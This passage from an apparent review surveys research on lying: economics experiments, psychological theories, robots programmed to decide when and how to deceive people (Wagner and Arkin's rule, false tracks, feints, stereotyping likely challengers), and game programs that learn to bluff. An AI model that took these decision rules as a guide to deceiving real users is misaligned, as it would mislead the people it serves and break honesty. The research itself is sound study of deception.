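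The theory predicts how much a listener can learn, not how often a speaker lies. In equilibrium, the listener knows what each message means and allows for the speaker's interests, so the speaker cannot systematically mislead her even if his words are literally false. Real listeners are more trusting than the theory assumes. When Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues had people with opposed interests play a game, only about 9% of listeners said they had ignored the message. Real speakers are also more honest than their payoffs would suggest.

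### Lying when someone else pays for it

Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues used a game from Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) in which a sender tells a receiver which of two options pays the receiver more. In every version, option A paid the receiver more and option B paid the sender more, so a selfish sender who expected the receiver to follow the message would lie and recommend B. About 80% of receivers followed the message, and senders expected about that many to do so.

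Gneezy varied what the lie would gain the sender and cost the receiver. He also ran versions without messages, in which one person simply chose between A and B and the receiver had no say. To keep the chances comparable, that person's choice took effect only 80% of the time. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, report the results:

| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B when no message was involved |
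|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Senders lied half as often when a lie cost the other player $10 instead of $1 and the sender's gain stayed the same. When the sender's gain also rose to $10, lying tripled from that lower rate. A theory of selfish players predicts neither change, because lying raised the sender's expected payment in all three versions of the game.

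The last column separates two reasons for honesty, dislike of lying and concern for the other player's money. Many people who were willing to take the money from the other player would not lie to get it, which suggests that they disliked lying itself. Economists describe this as a cost of lying, the amount a lie must earn before the person will tell it. People were also less willing to choose B when it did more harm. Dividing the share who lied by the share who chose B gives a rough estimate of how many of those who wanted B would lie for it: 55%, 40% and 57%. Much of the drop in lying therefore came from concern about the other player's money. Interdependence theory, which some roboticists use, treats such concern as part of a player's disposition.

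Gneezy's figures may overstate honesty because he counted every true message as honest, even if the sender told the truth expecting not to be believed. Sutter later found such double bluffs in this game.

Battigalli and colleagues explain the pattern by guilt. In their theory, a sender feels guilty to the extent that the receiver ends up with less than the sender thinks the receiver expected. The sender's satisfaction is

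own payment − *θ* × (receiver's expected payment − receiver's actual payment),

where *θ* measures sensitivity to guilt and the bracket counts as zero if the receiver does better than expected. Suppose the sender thinks the receiver expects $12. In the first version, the lie cuts the receiver's payment from $6 to $5, which adds $1 of disappointment for a gain of $1. In the second, the payment falls from $15 to $5. The receiver goes from no disappointment to $7 of it, again for a gain of $1. In the third, the lie adds the same $7 but gains $10. People should therefore lie least in the second version and most in the third, as they did.

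This theory also explains why poker players can lie without remorse. Battigalli and colleagues retell a story by the professional Phil Hellmuth, who won a hand with a ten and a six that he didn't have to show. When Johnny Chan guessed at his cards, Hellmuth said he had held a ten and a jack. He writes that he never lies outside poker but regards such statements as part of bluffing. Chan presumably expected a lie, so the lie did not betray his trust. The same should hold for Bluff, where everybody expects false claims, so people will probably lie more readily there than in Gneezy's game.

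Guilt does not fully explain why people avoid lying. Battigalli and colleagues acknowledge that many people dislike lying even when the lie would earn everyone more money. They add that a general dislike of lying would lead receivers to expect more, which would make lying feel worse even to senders who don't mind lying itself.

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) gave another reason for honesty, which applies even when a lie would harm nobody. According to their theory of self-concept maintenance, people want the money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. They settle for small lies, which they can excuse, and avoid large ones even when nobody could catch them. In Bluff, such a player might add one false card to a real pair but hesitate to pass off four other cards as kings.

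The theory also implies that reminding people of their moral standards should make them more honest. Mazar and colleagues reported this effect after asking people to recall the Ten Commandments, but a large multi-laboratory replication published in 2018 did not find it. This failure weakens the evidence about reminders more than the idea that people balance money against self-image, since people in many other experiments have also stopped short of the largest lie available. However, a player who expects to be challenged has another reason to keep lies small, and a game with no risk of detection cannot measure how much that reason matters.

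### Liars and listeners who reason about each other

*Lying and Mistrust in the Continuous Deception Game* (Beck, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose how much to lie and how much to doubt. An adviser knew the best amount to invest and gained if the investor put in too much. The investor knew only the figure the adviser reported. Advisers overstated the best amount by about 148% on average, while investors suspected an overstatement of only 56%. Yet advisers seldom told the largest lie available, because they correctly expected investors to distrust extreme figures much more. Players' beliefs about each other predicted how much they lied and doubted.

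*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models this kind of reasoning mathematically and tests the model with a game. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver, who can see the mix in the box but not the draw, either accepts the report or challenges it. If the receiver accepts, the sender scores a point for every red marble reported and the receiver a point for every blue one. If the receiver challenges a lie, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. If the receiver challenges a true report, both score as if the receiver had accepted, except that the receiver loses five points.

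Players have more reason to challenge a high report than a low one. The researchers told players to win by as many points as possible. A player with that aim does better on average by challenging a report of *r* red marbles if the chance of a lie is above 5/(5 + 2*r*). This threshold is 1/3 for a report of five and 1/5 for a report of ten. In two-player Bluff, the threshold is 1/2 regardless of how many cards the player claims.

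A sender facing a receiver who challenges at random should always report ten, since a big lie is no riskier than a small one. A receiver who expects this will challenge reports of ten. A sender who expects that will report something more believable, such as seven, and the receiver can adjust again. When the players' goals conflict, this reasoning may never settle. Oey and colleagues therefore assume that each player imagines a mixture of opponents, some of whom challenge or report at random while others think one or more steps ahead. The player works out the expected score of each option against this mixture and usually, but not always, chooses a good one.

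The study compared its model with simpler ones. In two, based on theories of self-image and lying costs, liars add a small amount to the truth, whoever the receiver is. In a third, senders want points but think receivers challenge at random. None of the three predicts that the mix of marbles in the box will affect the size of the lies.

In the first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds, taking turns as sender and receiver. They thought they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer program. The researchers hid the outcome of individual rounds to keep players from simply learning how the program played. Students lied more often when they had drawn few red marbles, and they adjusted their lies to the share of red marbles in the box. The average false report was 4.80 red marbles when 20% of the box was red, 5.48 when half was, and 6.33 when 80% was. When the researchers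 reversed the scoring so that senders wanted blue marbles, the average false report was lower for each box but still rose with the share of red.

As receivers, the students were suspicious of reports that were unlikely or suited the sender. When half the marbles were red, they were most willing to accept a report of about 3.6 red marbles if the sender wanted red, and about 6.6 if the sender wanted blue. A receiver who considered only probability would have found a report of five most believable in both cases.

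These results don't show whether senders thought about the receiver or only about what they themselves would find believable. In the second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver could see only part of the box through a window, while the sender could see both the whole box and the receiver's view. For example, 80% of the visible marbles might be red when only 20% of the marbles in the whole box were. The size of senders' lies depended mainly on what the receiver could see and much less on the true mix. Senders also lied more often when the window showed more red marbles, which would make a high report easier to believe.

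The main objection to the model is that nobody has measured how many steps ahead people think. Researchers usually choose the number of steps to fit human behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence that players reason through each one. The second experiment partly answers the objection because it tests a prediction that doesn't depend on the exact number. It found that senders took account of what the receiver knew, however they reasoned.

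The experiments are weaker evidence against lying costs. In Oey, Schachner and Vul's *Designing good deception*, which describes an earlier version of the game, the instructions told students to beat their opponent "into the ground". Such instructions make lying part of the task and probably remove much of the guilt. In other settings, lying costs may still affect whether somebody lies, while reasoning about the listener shapes which lie they tell.

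By the same reasoning, a liar in Bluff should name a rank that she holds herself, because her opponent is then less likely to have enough cards of that rank to know she is lying. She should also avoid a rank that he has just picked up.

### Theories of how liars behave and what listeners believe

Papers on robots that lie often cite three psychological theories together, but only one of them is much use for predicting when a person will choose to lie.

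Interpersonal deception theory, which Buller and Burgoon set out in 1996, is mainly about how liars behave during a conversation. Liars try to control their words, their behaviour and the impression they make, but they still show some signs of strain. Listeners become suspicious and show it, perhaps by asking more questions, and liars notice this and adjust. A werewolf who hears doubt in another player's voice might become friendlier and offer more detail. The theory therefore predicts that a liar's behaviour will change as the conversation goes on. It applies best to hidden-role and negotiation games, and less well to Bluff, where a claim takes a few seconds and has fixed wording. Researchers can use a robot that speaks only prepared lines to study how a person adapts to it, but not how the two adapt to each other.

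DePaulo, Ansfield and Bell objected in 1996 that the theory is a long list of propositions without an underlying mechanism to explain them. Its defenders reply that conversations have many interacting causes and that researchers can test each proposition separately. That is a fair defence of the research, but it makes the theory as a whole hard to refute. The theory can explain a liar who becomes more relaxed as controlling her behaviour and one who becomes more tense as showing the strain, so a test is useful only if researchers predict which will happen before they run it.

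The four-factor theory, which Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal proposed in 1981, attributes the outward signs of lying to arousal, emotions such as guilt or fear, the mental effort of inventing a story, and attempts to control one's behaviour. Arousal might raise the pitch of a player's voice, effort might slow her answer, and too much control might make her look stiff. Experiments that measure heart rate, skin conductance or blinking during a game rely on similar ideas. The theory only describes what happens when a player lies, so it cannot predict how often she will lie.

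None of the four factors is unique to lying. An honest player may fear that nobody will believe her, and in Foucher and Huckauf's dice game, players who contested a bid showed some of the same signs as liars. Oey and colleagues describe signs in a speaker's face and manner as weak and unreliable evidence of a lie. Supporters of the theory can reply that it predicts signs only when lying is stressful or difficult. A large 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues gives this some support, since signs were clearer when liars had a strong motive to succeed, especially one that concerned their self-image rather than money. By the same reasoning, signs of a permitted lie told for a few points in a card game should be among the hardest to find.

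Truth-default theory, which Levine published in 2014, is mainly about what the listener believes. People normally assume statements are true without considering whether they might be lies, and they become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive, an odd manner or a contradiction with known facts. This is usually sensible because most people rarely lie. About 4.5% of the messages in the large Diplomacy dataset were deceptive, so a player who believed every message would have been right more than 95% of the time. A player who believed all of Ana's claims would have been right about only 45% of them.

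Levine's theory also predicts that people lie when the truth stands in the way of what they want. Students in the marble game lied more after a poor draw, which supports this prediction. The theory doesn't predict how large the lie will be or how great an obstacle the truth must be before someone lies.

The psychologist Street disputes that people believe others by default. In his view, listeners with little evidence about a particular statement make an informed guess from the situation. They usually guess that it is true because most statements are, but they would guess the opposite where lying is common. The receivers in the marble game seem to fit this account, as they used the mix of marbles and the sender's incentives to decide which reports to doubt. Defenders of truth-default theory can answer that the rules of a bluffing game prompt suspicion, so the default no longer applies. The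 two accounts differ more clearly in games where people could be suspicious but have little reason to doubt any particular statement. In the Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded, people seldom suspected one another's messages, even though they knew the game rewards betrayal.

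## How can a robot decide when to lie?

A robot playing Bluff could use the same arithmetic as Ana if its program contained numbers for the value of each result and the likelihood of a challenge. Some roboticists have built such programs on interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Kelley and Thibaut set out in 1978. According to the theory, people respond to the pattern of possible gains and losses in a situation but weigh them according to their own character, so a kind player and a selfish one may act differently in the same game.

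### Situations that call for deception

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, represent a situation as an outcome matrix, a table of what each player gains or loses for every pair of actions. From the matrix they calculate two numbers, using a method from *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (2008). Dependence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much each player's outcome depends on the other's actions. Correspondence runs from −1, where anything that helps one player hurts the other, to 1, where their interests coincide. Under their rule, a situation warrants deception when dependence is high and correspondence is low. The robot gains nothing by misleading a player who cannot affect its outcome, and it usually has no need to mislead one who wants the same thing.

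The prisoner's dilemma shows where the numbers come from. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore always gains a player 4, while the other player's defection always costs her 8. Dependence is the share of the variation in her outcomes that her own choice does not account for. Variation is measured in squares, so dependence is 64/(16 + 64) = 0.8. Correspondence is the correlation between the two players' outcomes across the four results, which here is −0.8. The same calculations reproduce the scores that Wagner and Arkin give for all five of their examples:

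| Situation | Dependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: both gain by helping each other | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive: one player's gain is the other's loss | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust: cooperation is best, but only if both cooperate | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken: each chooses a safe action or a risky one | 1.0 | 0.2 | Borderline |

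The thresholds in this version are 0.49 for dependence and −0.33 for correspondence. Chicken has the same two scores as the trust situation, so strictly it should not warrant deception. Wagner and Arkin call it borderline because a bigger reward for the risky action could change the result. Wagner and Arkin (2009) first set the dependence threshold at 0.66. Their competitive example scored 0.5 and would have failed that test, although they listed it as warranting deception. It passes the later threshold by 0.01. The examples therefore illustrate the rule but are poor evidence for it. Wagner and Arkin call for psychological experiments to check whether people deceive in the situations the rule selects.

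The rule also applies to the game as a whole rather than to individual turns. In two-player Bluff, for example, a player may have to choose between discarding an honest pair and lying about four cards. If outcomes are measured by the change in card lead, dependence is 0.91 and correspondence is −1, so the situation warrants deception whoever the opponent is. But the lie is worthwhile only against an opponent who challenges less than a third of the time. Wagner and Arkin allow for this by calling their two conditions necessary but not sufficient. The robot must also have a false message that will influence the other player.

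To estimate how much the rule might help, they generated 1,000 matrices of random numbers and had two simulated players choose actions from them. The rule picked out 19.1% of the matrices, and a player who deceived in those cases earned significantly more overall than one who never deceived. The size of the advantage depends on how often the simulated victim is assumed to act on the deceiver's false version of the matrix, which was every time in one test and 80% of the time in another.

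Another program chooses the false message. In a game of hide-and-seek, the hiding robot works out which beliefs would send the seeker the wrong way. It then predicts the effect of each signal it could leave, such as false tracks, and picks the one that comes closest to producing those beliefs. In simulations with three corridors, the hider escaped 78% of the time when it had no information about the seeker's sensors and 95% when it had information about all of them. If the seeker chose a corridor at random, the hider would escape about 67% of the time.

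Wagner and Arkin repeated the game with two small wheeled robots. The hider knocked over coloured markers on the way to one hiding place and then went to another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials, barely more than the 13 or so expected by chance. But in seven trials, including all five failures, the hider had knocked over the wrong markers or none. In the other 13, it left the intended signal and the seeker went the wrong way every time. No person took part, and the seeker's program always trusted the markers, whereas a person who had been fooled once might not.

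### Dispositions

A player's disposition is its stable way of weighing its own gains and the other player's. In interdependence theory, a player sees the given matrix, which shows the actual rewards, and transforms it into an effective matrix, which shows how much those rewards matter to that player. A robot can calculate the effective matrix with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a robot knows which of two boxes holds the better prize and tells a person which one to open. The person either follows the advice or does the opposite. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the robot's outcome and the second is the person's:

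| | Person follows the advice | Person does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tells the truth | 4, 6 | 7, 0 |
| Robot lies | 7, 0 | 4, 6 |

If the robot expects the person to follow its advice, only the first column matters. Five of the eight dispositions that Wagner lists would transform that column as follows:

| Disposition | What the robot looks for | Truth | Lie | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
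| Egoistic | Highest outcome for itself | 4 | 7 | Lie |
| Altruistic | Highest outcome for the person | 6 | 0 | Truth |
| Cooperative | Highest total | 10 | 7 | Truth |
| Competitive | Largest lead over the person | −2 | 7 | Lie |
| Fair | Smallest gap between them | 2 | 7 | Truth |

If the robot expects the person to do the opposite of what it says, every choice in the last column reverses. The egoistic robot then tells the truth to mislead, which is a double bluff, and the altruistic robot lies to help. To decide whether to lie, the robot therefore needs a disposition, a matrix and a prediction of how the person will respond.

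### The card-colour game

Wagner tried out two of these dispositions on a Nao, the humanoid robot that Ahmad and colleagues used for Bluff. The robot looks at a playing card through its camera, and a person guesses whether the card is red or black. The robot then announces whether the guess was right, without showing the card. In the cooperative game, both players get 10 points if the person believes the guess was right and lose 10 if not, whatever the card's actual color. In the competitive game, the person's points are the same but the robot's are reversed.

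In the cooperative game, an egoistic robot and an altruistic one both want the person to believe the guess was right, so both should lie after every wrong guess. In the competitive game, the altruistic robot should still lie after every wrong guess, while the egoistic robot should lie after every right one.

Wagner ran 20 rounds in each of the four conditions, with a coin flip deciding each guess. The robot did exactly what the theory predicts:

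| Game | Robot | Lied after right guesses | Lied after wrong guesses | Lied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Altruistic | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Cooperative | Egoistic | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Competitive | Altruistic | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| Competitive | Egoistic | 100% | 0% | 55% |

The overall rates in the last column result from the coin flips. In the cooperative game, the egoistic robot lied more than the altruistic one only because the coin gave it 14 wrong guesses and gave the altruistic robot 12.

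Wagner's table of points seems to contain a mistake. For an altruistic robot playing the competitive game, it lists an average of −10 for the person and 10 for the robot. But this robot always told the person that the guess was right, and under the rules the person then gains 10 points and the robot loses 10. The listed figures match those for the egoistic robot in the next column, so they may have been copied from there. The mistake doesn't affect the record of when the robot lied.

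The pattern of lies follows almost entirely from the programming. Wagner supplied the points and the disposition, and the robot chose the announcement with the higher value, so anyone could have worked out the results on paper. The 80 rounds did show that the robot could recognize the cards, understand the spoken guesses and play the game through. Wagner stresses that the robot had no concept of a lie, which is a fair point about the program. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to lie after a right guess, and it lied only when the false announcement scored higher. Wagner describes the work as a proof of concept.

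A real opponent would also create a problem that does not arise with the coin. The robot always announced "right" in three of the conditions and always announced "wrong" in the fourth. A person who noticed this would stop believing the robot. Since the points depend on the robot being believed, the matrix would then no longer describe the game.

Altruistic and egoistic players lie in the same way in the cooperative game, so a robot can't tell a person's disposition from their behaviour there. Wagner suggests that the robot may need to put the person in a situation of conflict to find out.

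Outside such a game, altruistic lies might help people. Shim and Arkin tested this in *Other-oriented Robot Deception* with 34 older adults who sorted pills while answering memory questions. A Nao robot reacted to their answers with happy or sad gestures. For half of the participants, it sometimes reacted happily to a wrong answer. These people reported less frustration than those who received honest feedback, but they did not answer more questions correctly.

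### When the person can challenge

In Wagner's second experiment, the person could challenge the robot's announcement. The game was competitive, and the person always guessed right, so the robot had to choose between admitting this and lying. The truth left it at −10 points. An unchallenged lie earned it 10, and Wagner describes the penalty for a caught lie as −20. If *p* is the chance of a challenge, a lie then earns on average

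10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

This is more than −10 as long as *p* is below 2/3.

The reported scores suggest a harsher penalty, because they add up only if the robot lost 30 points in all for a caught lie. Presumably it lost 10 when the person learned that the guess was right and 20 more as a punishment. A lie then earns 10 − 40*p* on average, so it beats the truth only if *p* is below 1/2.

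The best policy is the same under either penalty because Wagner's two kinds of opponent challenged at rates far from both thresholds. People in an orange prisoner's uniform challenged with a probability of 0.8 and people in a green doctor's uniform with a probability of 0.2, so the robot should lie to those in green and tell the truth to those in orange. The robot did not know these probabilities at first, so it estimated each person's tendency to challenge from their behaviour over six rounds. After each game, it grouped that person with others who had behaved similarly and learned which uniform went with which group. It could then use a new person's uniform to predict how often they would challenge. Wagner calls this prediction a stereotype.

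Two control versions played against the same schedule of challenges. One learned about each person but did not carry the lesson over to the next. The other learned nothing and assumed that everyone had a 50% chance of challenging. Each version played 24 rounds, six with each of four people:

| What the robot learned | Lied to likely challengers | Lied to unlikely challengers | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
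| Individuals and uniforms | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Individuals only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | −240 |

All the scores are negative because the person always guessed right. A robot that never lied would have scored −240, the same as the robot that always lied. Learning helped because it made the robot selective about when to lie. With the harsher penalty, a robot that knew both probabilities from the start would have scored about −96 on average, so even the best version lost many points while it was learning.

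These differences come from very few decisions. A robot loses 20 points in a round if it chooses wrongly between truth and a lie, so the best robot's 80-point lead over the worst amounts to four rounds. With 12 rounds against each kind of opponent, the difference between lying 25% and 50% of the time is three lies. The people also followed a random schedule set in advance. A real player who caught the robot lying might challenge more often, and one who realized that the uniform mattered might change clothes. The equilibrium strategies for poker guard against opponents who adapt like this, but Wagner's robot only estimates a fixed probability.

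### Feints in a game with real opponents

*Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents* (de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, 2020) tests a related rule in RoboTower, a game against people who try to win. The game takes place on a square playground four metres wide, with a tower one metre high in each corner. A wheeled robot wins if it knocks over any tower. The person wins by capturing all four, which requires holding down the button on each tower for a total of ten seconds. The robot may not attack a captured tower or one whose button the person is pressing, and it avoids collisions, so the person can defend a tower by standing in the way.

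The robot deceives by feinting, which means heading towards one tower and then attacking another. A feint is not a lie, because the robot makes no statement, but it is deception in the wider sense. To decide when to feint, the robot repeatedly goes through these steps:

1. It rates each tower by how much closer it is to the robot than to the person.
2. It builds outcome matrices for every pair of towers that the two players might choose. The robot does better if they go to different towers, and the person does better if they go to the same one.
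3. It calculates dependence and correspondence from the matrices. If dependence is above 0.6 and correspondence is below −0.6, it decides to feint.
4. It takes the two towers that promise it the most. The one that would attract the person more becomes the false target, and the other becomes the real one.

de Oliveira and colleagues set the two thresholds by trial and error to suit average players. They state that dependence runs from −1 to 0 and correspondence from 0 to 1, which would mean that the robot never feinted. The two ranges are probably swapped. Unlike the fixed matrices of the card game, these change as the players move, so the rule can pick out particular moments for deception within a single game.

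The researchers programmed two kinds of feint. In the "static" version, the robot plans its whole path in advance and keeps a constant speed. It either drives between the two towers and turns late, or heads for the false target and then changes direction. If the person blocks it for too long, it abandons the plan. In the "dynamic" version, the robot plans only where it will reveal its real target. Once there, it turns sharply and speeds up.

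The 78 participants were students and visitors to a science fair, mostly aged 18 to 33. Each played one version of the game: 26 faced a robot that never feinted, 26 faced one that used static feints, and 26 faced one that used dynamic feints. The researchers did not tell participants that the robot might deceive them, though some may have watched earlier games. Most people beat the robot that never feinted. With static feints, the robot won about as often as people did, and with dynamic feints it beat most players.

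After the game, players in both feinting groups agreed much more strongly than those in the third group that the robot "did some feints", so they had noticed the deception. They also reported having more fun, although this difference was smaller. There was no significant difference in fun between the two kinds of feint.

The robot that never feinted was easy to beat, so players may have had more fun with the feinting robot because the game was harder, not because the robot deceived them. Testing a faster robot that never feinted would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers limited how fast the robot could move for safety.

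Players also tended to agree more that the robot "wanted to win" if it had feinted. De Oliveira and colleagues report a significant difference from the honest robot only for the static feints. However, the dynamic feints had the larger test statistic, and recalculating the corrected p-values from these statistics gives 0.048 for the dynamic feints and 0.055 for the static ones. The two results seem to be swapped in the table. Both values are so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that neither kind of feint has a clear advantage.

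### Misleading the same person again

Each person in RoboTower played only one short game. In an earlier study with a robot arm, Dragan and colleagues had found that a feint that works once may fail against an opponent who has seen it. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) tried to avoid this problem by varying the deception. Sixty people aged 18 to 25 each played 20 rounds, in which they watched a simulated robot move towards one of two targets on a screen. As it moved, they slid a pointer between left and right to show which target they expected.

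The robot could head for the wrong target before turning, zigzag between the two targets, drive up the middle until late, or go straight to the real target. It could also end any of the first three movements with a switch to the other target. Going straight is honest, but someone who has learned to expect a trick may misread it.

For half of the participants, the robot chose among the four movements with equal probability in every round. For the others, it used an adaptive method. After each movement, it transferred half of that movement's probability to the ones it had used less. A movement that began with a 25% chance would fall to 12.5% after its first use, and each of the others would rise to about 29%.

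Ayub and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the pointer and the real target. An error of 0 means the person was right throughout, 1 means wrong throughout, and a pointer left in the middle gives 0.5. With the adaptive robot, the average error began at 0.57 and then stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. With the random robot, it fell, and from the fifth round on it was significantly lower than with the adaptive robot. In every round from the fifth to the nineteenth, people facing the adaptive robot also kept changing their minds late in the movement more than the others did.

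All the participants who faced the adaptive robot and answered the final questions said its movements were intentional. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it an average of 6.8 for intelligence and 6.1 for entertainment, but only 2.2 for trust. The other group did not give ratings, so it is unclear from these scores whether the adaptive method affected how people saw the robot.

It is odd that the random robot was easier to predict, because its past movements contained no information about the next one. The adaptive robot's past movements did give a clue, since it was less likely to repeat what it had just done. Ayub and colleagues suggest that repeated movements stop fooling people, and the random robot repeated itself more often. The participants may also have expected repetition, in which case a robot that avoids it will keep fooling them. An opponent who worked out the adaptive method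 could exploit it by betting on whichever movement the robot had used least.

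## How do trained game programs learn to bluff and break promises?

Wagner's robot and RoboTower deceived people because programmers had given them a rule for when to do so. Poker programs can learn to bluff without such a rule. They start by playing at random, play an enormous number of hands against copies of themselves, and gradually shift towards the choices that would have won more money. They learn to bluff because bluffing makes money against an opponent who folds too often.

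### Learning from regret

One standard method is counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. The regret for an action is the amount it would have earned minus the amount the player's current strategy earned on average. After each round of play, the program goes through these steps at every decision in the game:

1. It works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.
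2. It subtracts what the player's current strategy earned, which gives the regret for each action.
3. It adds each regret to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring any action whose total is zero or less. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

"Counterfactual" means that the program weights each regret by how often the cards and the other player's choices lead to that decision, leaving out how often the player's own choices do. At the end, it averages the strategies from all the rounds.

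The poker endgame is small enough to work through by hand. Each player stakes $1, the bet is $2, and the bettor has a winning card a quarter of the time. As before, she bets every winning card, so she only has to learn what to do with a losing one. If she checks, she loses her $1 stake. If she bluffs, she wins $1 when her opponent folds and loses $3 when he calls. At first, both players choose at random.

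In round 1 he calls half the time, so a bluff loses $1 on average, the same as a check, and her regret for each is zero. Calling would have earned him more than folding, because 60% of her bets are bluffs, so in round 2 he calls every time. A bluff now earns −$3, a check earns −$1, and her even mix of the two earns −$2. Her regret for bluffing is −3 − (−2) = −1, and her regret for checking is −1 − (−2) = +1. Only checking has a positive total regret, so she stops bluffing in round 3.

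She doesn't stay honest for long. Her opponent still calls every bet, and since she now bets only winning cards, each call costs him $3 when folding would have cost $1. His total for folding rises, and by round 9 he always folds. A bluff would then win her $1 each time, while a check loses $1. Her total for bluffing, which had fallen to −9, now rises by $2 a round and becomes positive at the end of round 13. In round 14 her totals are 2 for bluffing and 1 for checking, so she bluffs with two-thirds of her losing cards.

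| Round | How often she bluffs with a losing card | How often he calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 25% |
| 9 to 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 67% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% |
| 16 | 100% | 61% |
| Average of all 16 | 23% | 43% |

The strategies change greatly from round to round, but their averages are already fairly close to the equilibrium, in which she bluffs with 17% of her losing cards and he calls half the time. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the averages get closer to an equilibrium as the rounds go on. The program records only that betting with a losing card sometimes earns more than checking, and nothing in the calculation refers to deception or the opponent's beliefs.

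The drawback is that visiting every decision takes a long time. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on Dudo, a relative of liar's dice, in which each added die made a round of training almost a hundred times slower. With seven dice, one round took about four and a half days for a single pair of rolls.

### Poker and Liar's Poker against people

Poker programs got around this problem by grouping similar hands and bets together and doing further calculations during play. In 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. In 2019 Pluribus, from the same line of research, came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of programs that deceive people, lists Pluribus because it bluffed human players into folding.

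The same survey includes DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar sent forces towards places it was not going to attack, and it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But it first learned from recordings of people's games, so it may have copied these feints. Programs that learn only by playing against themselves are better evidence that deception can arise without an example to follow.

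Solly, a program that Dewey and colleagues trained, plays Liar's Poker, a game that Wall Street traders played for high stakes in the 1980s using the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player sees only their own digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all the players' numbers, such as "four sevens". The next player must challenge the bid or make a higher one. If all the others challenge, the bidder can let the bid stand or, once, replace it with a higher one. When the bidding ends, the players count how often the digit appears. If the bid was right, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent. Otherwise, the bidder pays one unit to each.

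In Texas hold'em, all but two players usually fold soon after the first bets. In Liar's Poker nobody folds, so a bluff has to work against every other player. Dewey and colleagues used small versions of the game, with three or five digits per player instead of eight. Even so, the three-player version has about 10<sup>17</sup> possible states, too many to visit one by one with the regret method.

Solly instead uses a small neural network, which can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The network played billions of hands against itself. The training program subtracted a penalty from the network's winnings whenever the network's strategy differed from a fixed reference strategy. At intervals, the newly learned strategy became the reference. The penalty dampens swings like those in the table above. This method reliably approaches an equilibrium in two-player games, but it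 is not guaranteed to do so with three players.

Solly's human opponents had decades of experience, and several had worked at Salomon Brothers, the bank where the game was famous. Solly played 100 hands in each version:

| Version | Hands Solly won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | 48% | −4 | 10 |
| Two players, five digits each | 55% | +10 | 10 |
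| Three players, three digits each | 54% | +17 | 15 |

Dewey and colleagues describe Solly as the first AI to defeat elite players at a reduced form of the game. Their results support a weaker claim, that Solly's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the elite players' over 100 hands, because none of the three results differs significantly from breaking even. If Solly's lead in the three-player game was real, the researchers would have needed about 300 hands to show it.

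In the three-player game, Solly replaced its own challenged bid in about 33% of hands, while each person did so in about 8%. The replacement can be a bluff, because it suggests that the first bid was only a probe and that the player is really strong in another digit. Experienced players had long thought it a mistake to do this so often. Solly also got half of its wins from successful bids, compared with 31% for the people. In a three-player game, a successful bid earns two units and a successful challenge only one, which makes aggressive bidding attractive.

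Still, Solly has weaknesses that a patient opponent could use. Dewey and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat a frozen copy of it. In the two-player game with three digits, one such program won 12 units per 100 hands, whereas a player at equilibrium should roughly break even against anybody. Each person in the two-player matches played only 20 hands against Solly, which is very few for finding such a weakness, and Solly could not adapt to them either.

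Language models that had not trained on the game did worse. In matches of 1,000 hands, Solly won 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, two OpenAI models from 2025. Both estimated the odds from their own digits and generally assumed that Solly was not bluffing. When Dewey and colleagues showed newer models how often Solly would choose each action in the same position, most played better, and some beat Solly. No people played in these matches.

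### How Cicero's plans steered its messages

Self-play is a poor way to learn to talk to people, because two copies of a program can settle on a private code that means nothing to anyone else. In the three years before Meta's program Cicero, researchers had found a similar problem even in Diplomacy without messages. A self-play program that was superhuman in the two-player version did badly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect.

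Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained Cicero partly on 125,261 games that people played on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these games included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all.

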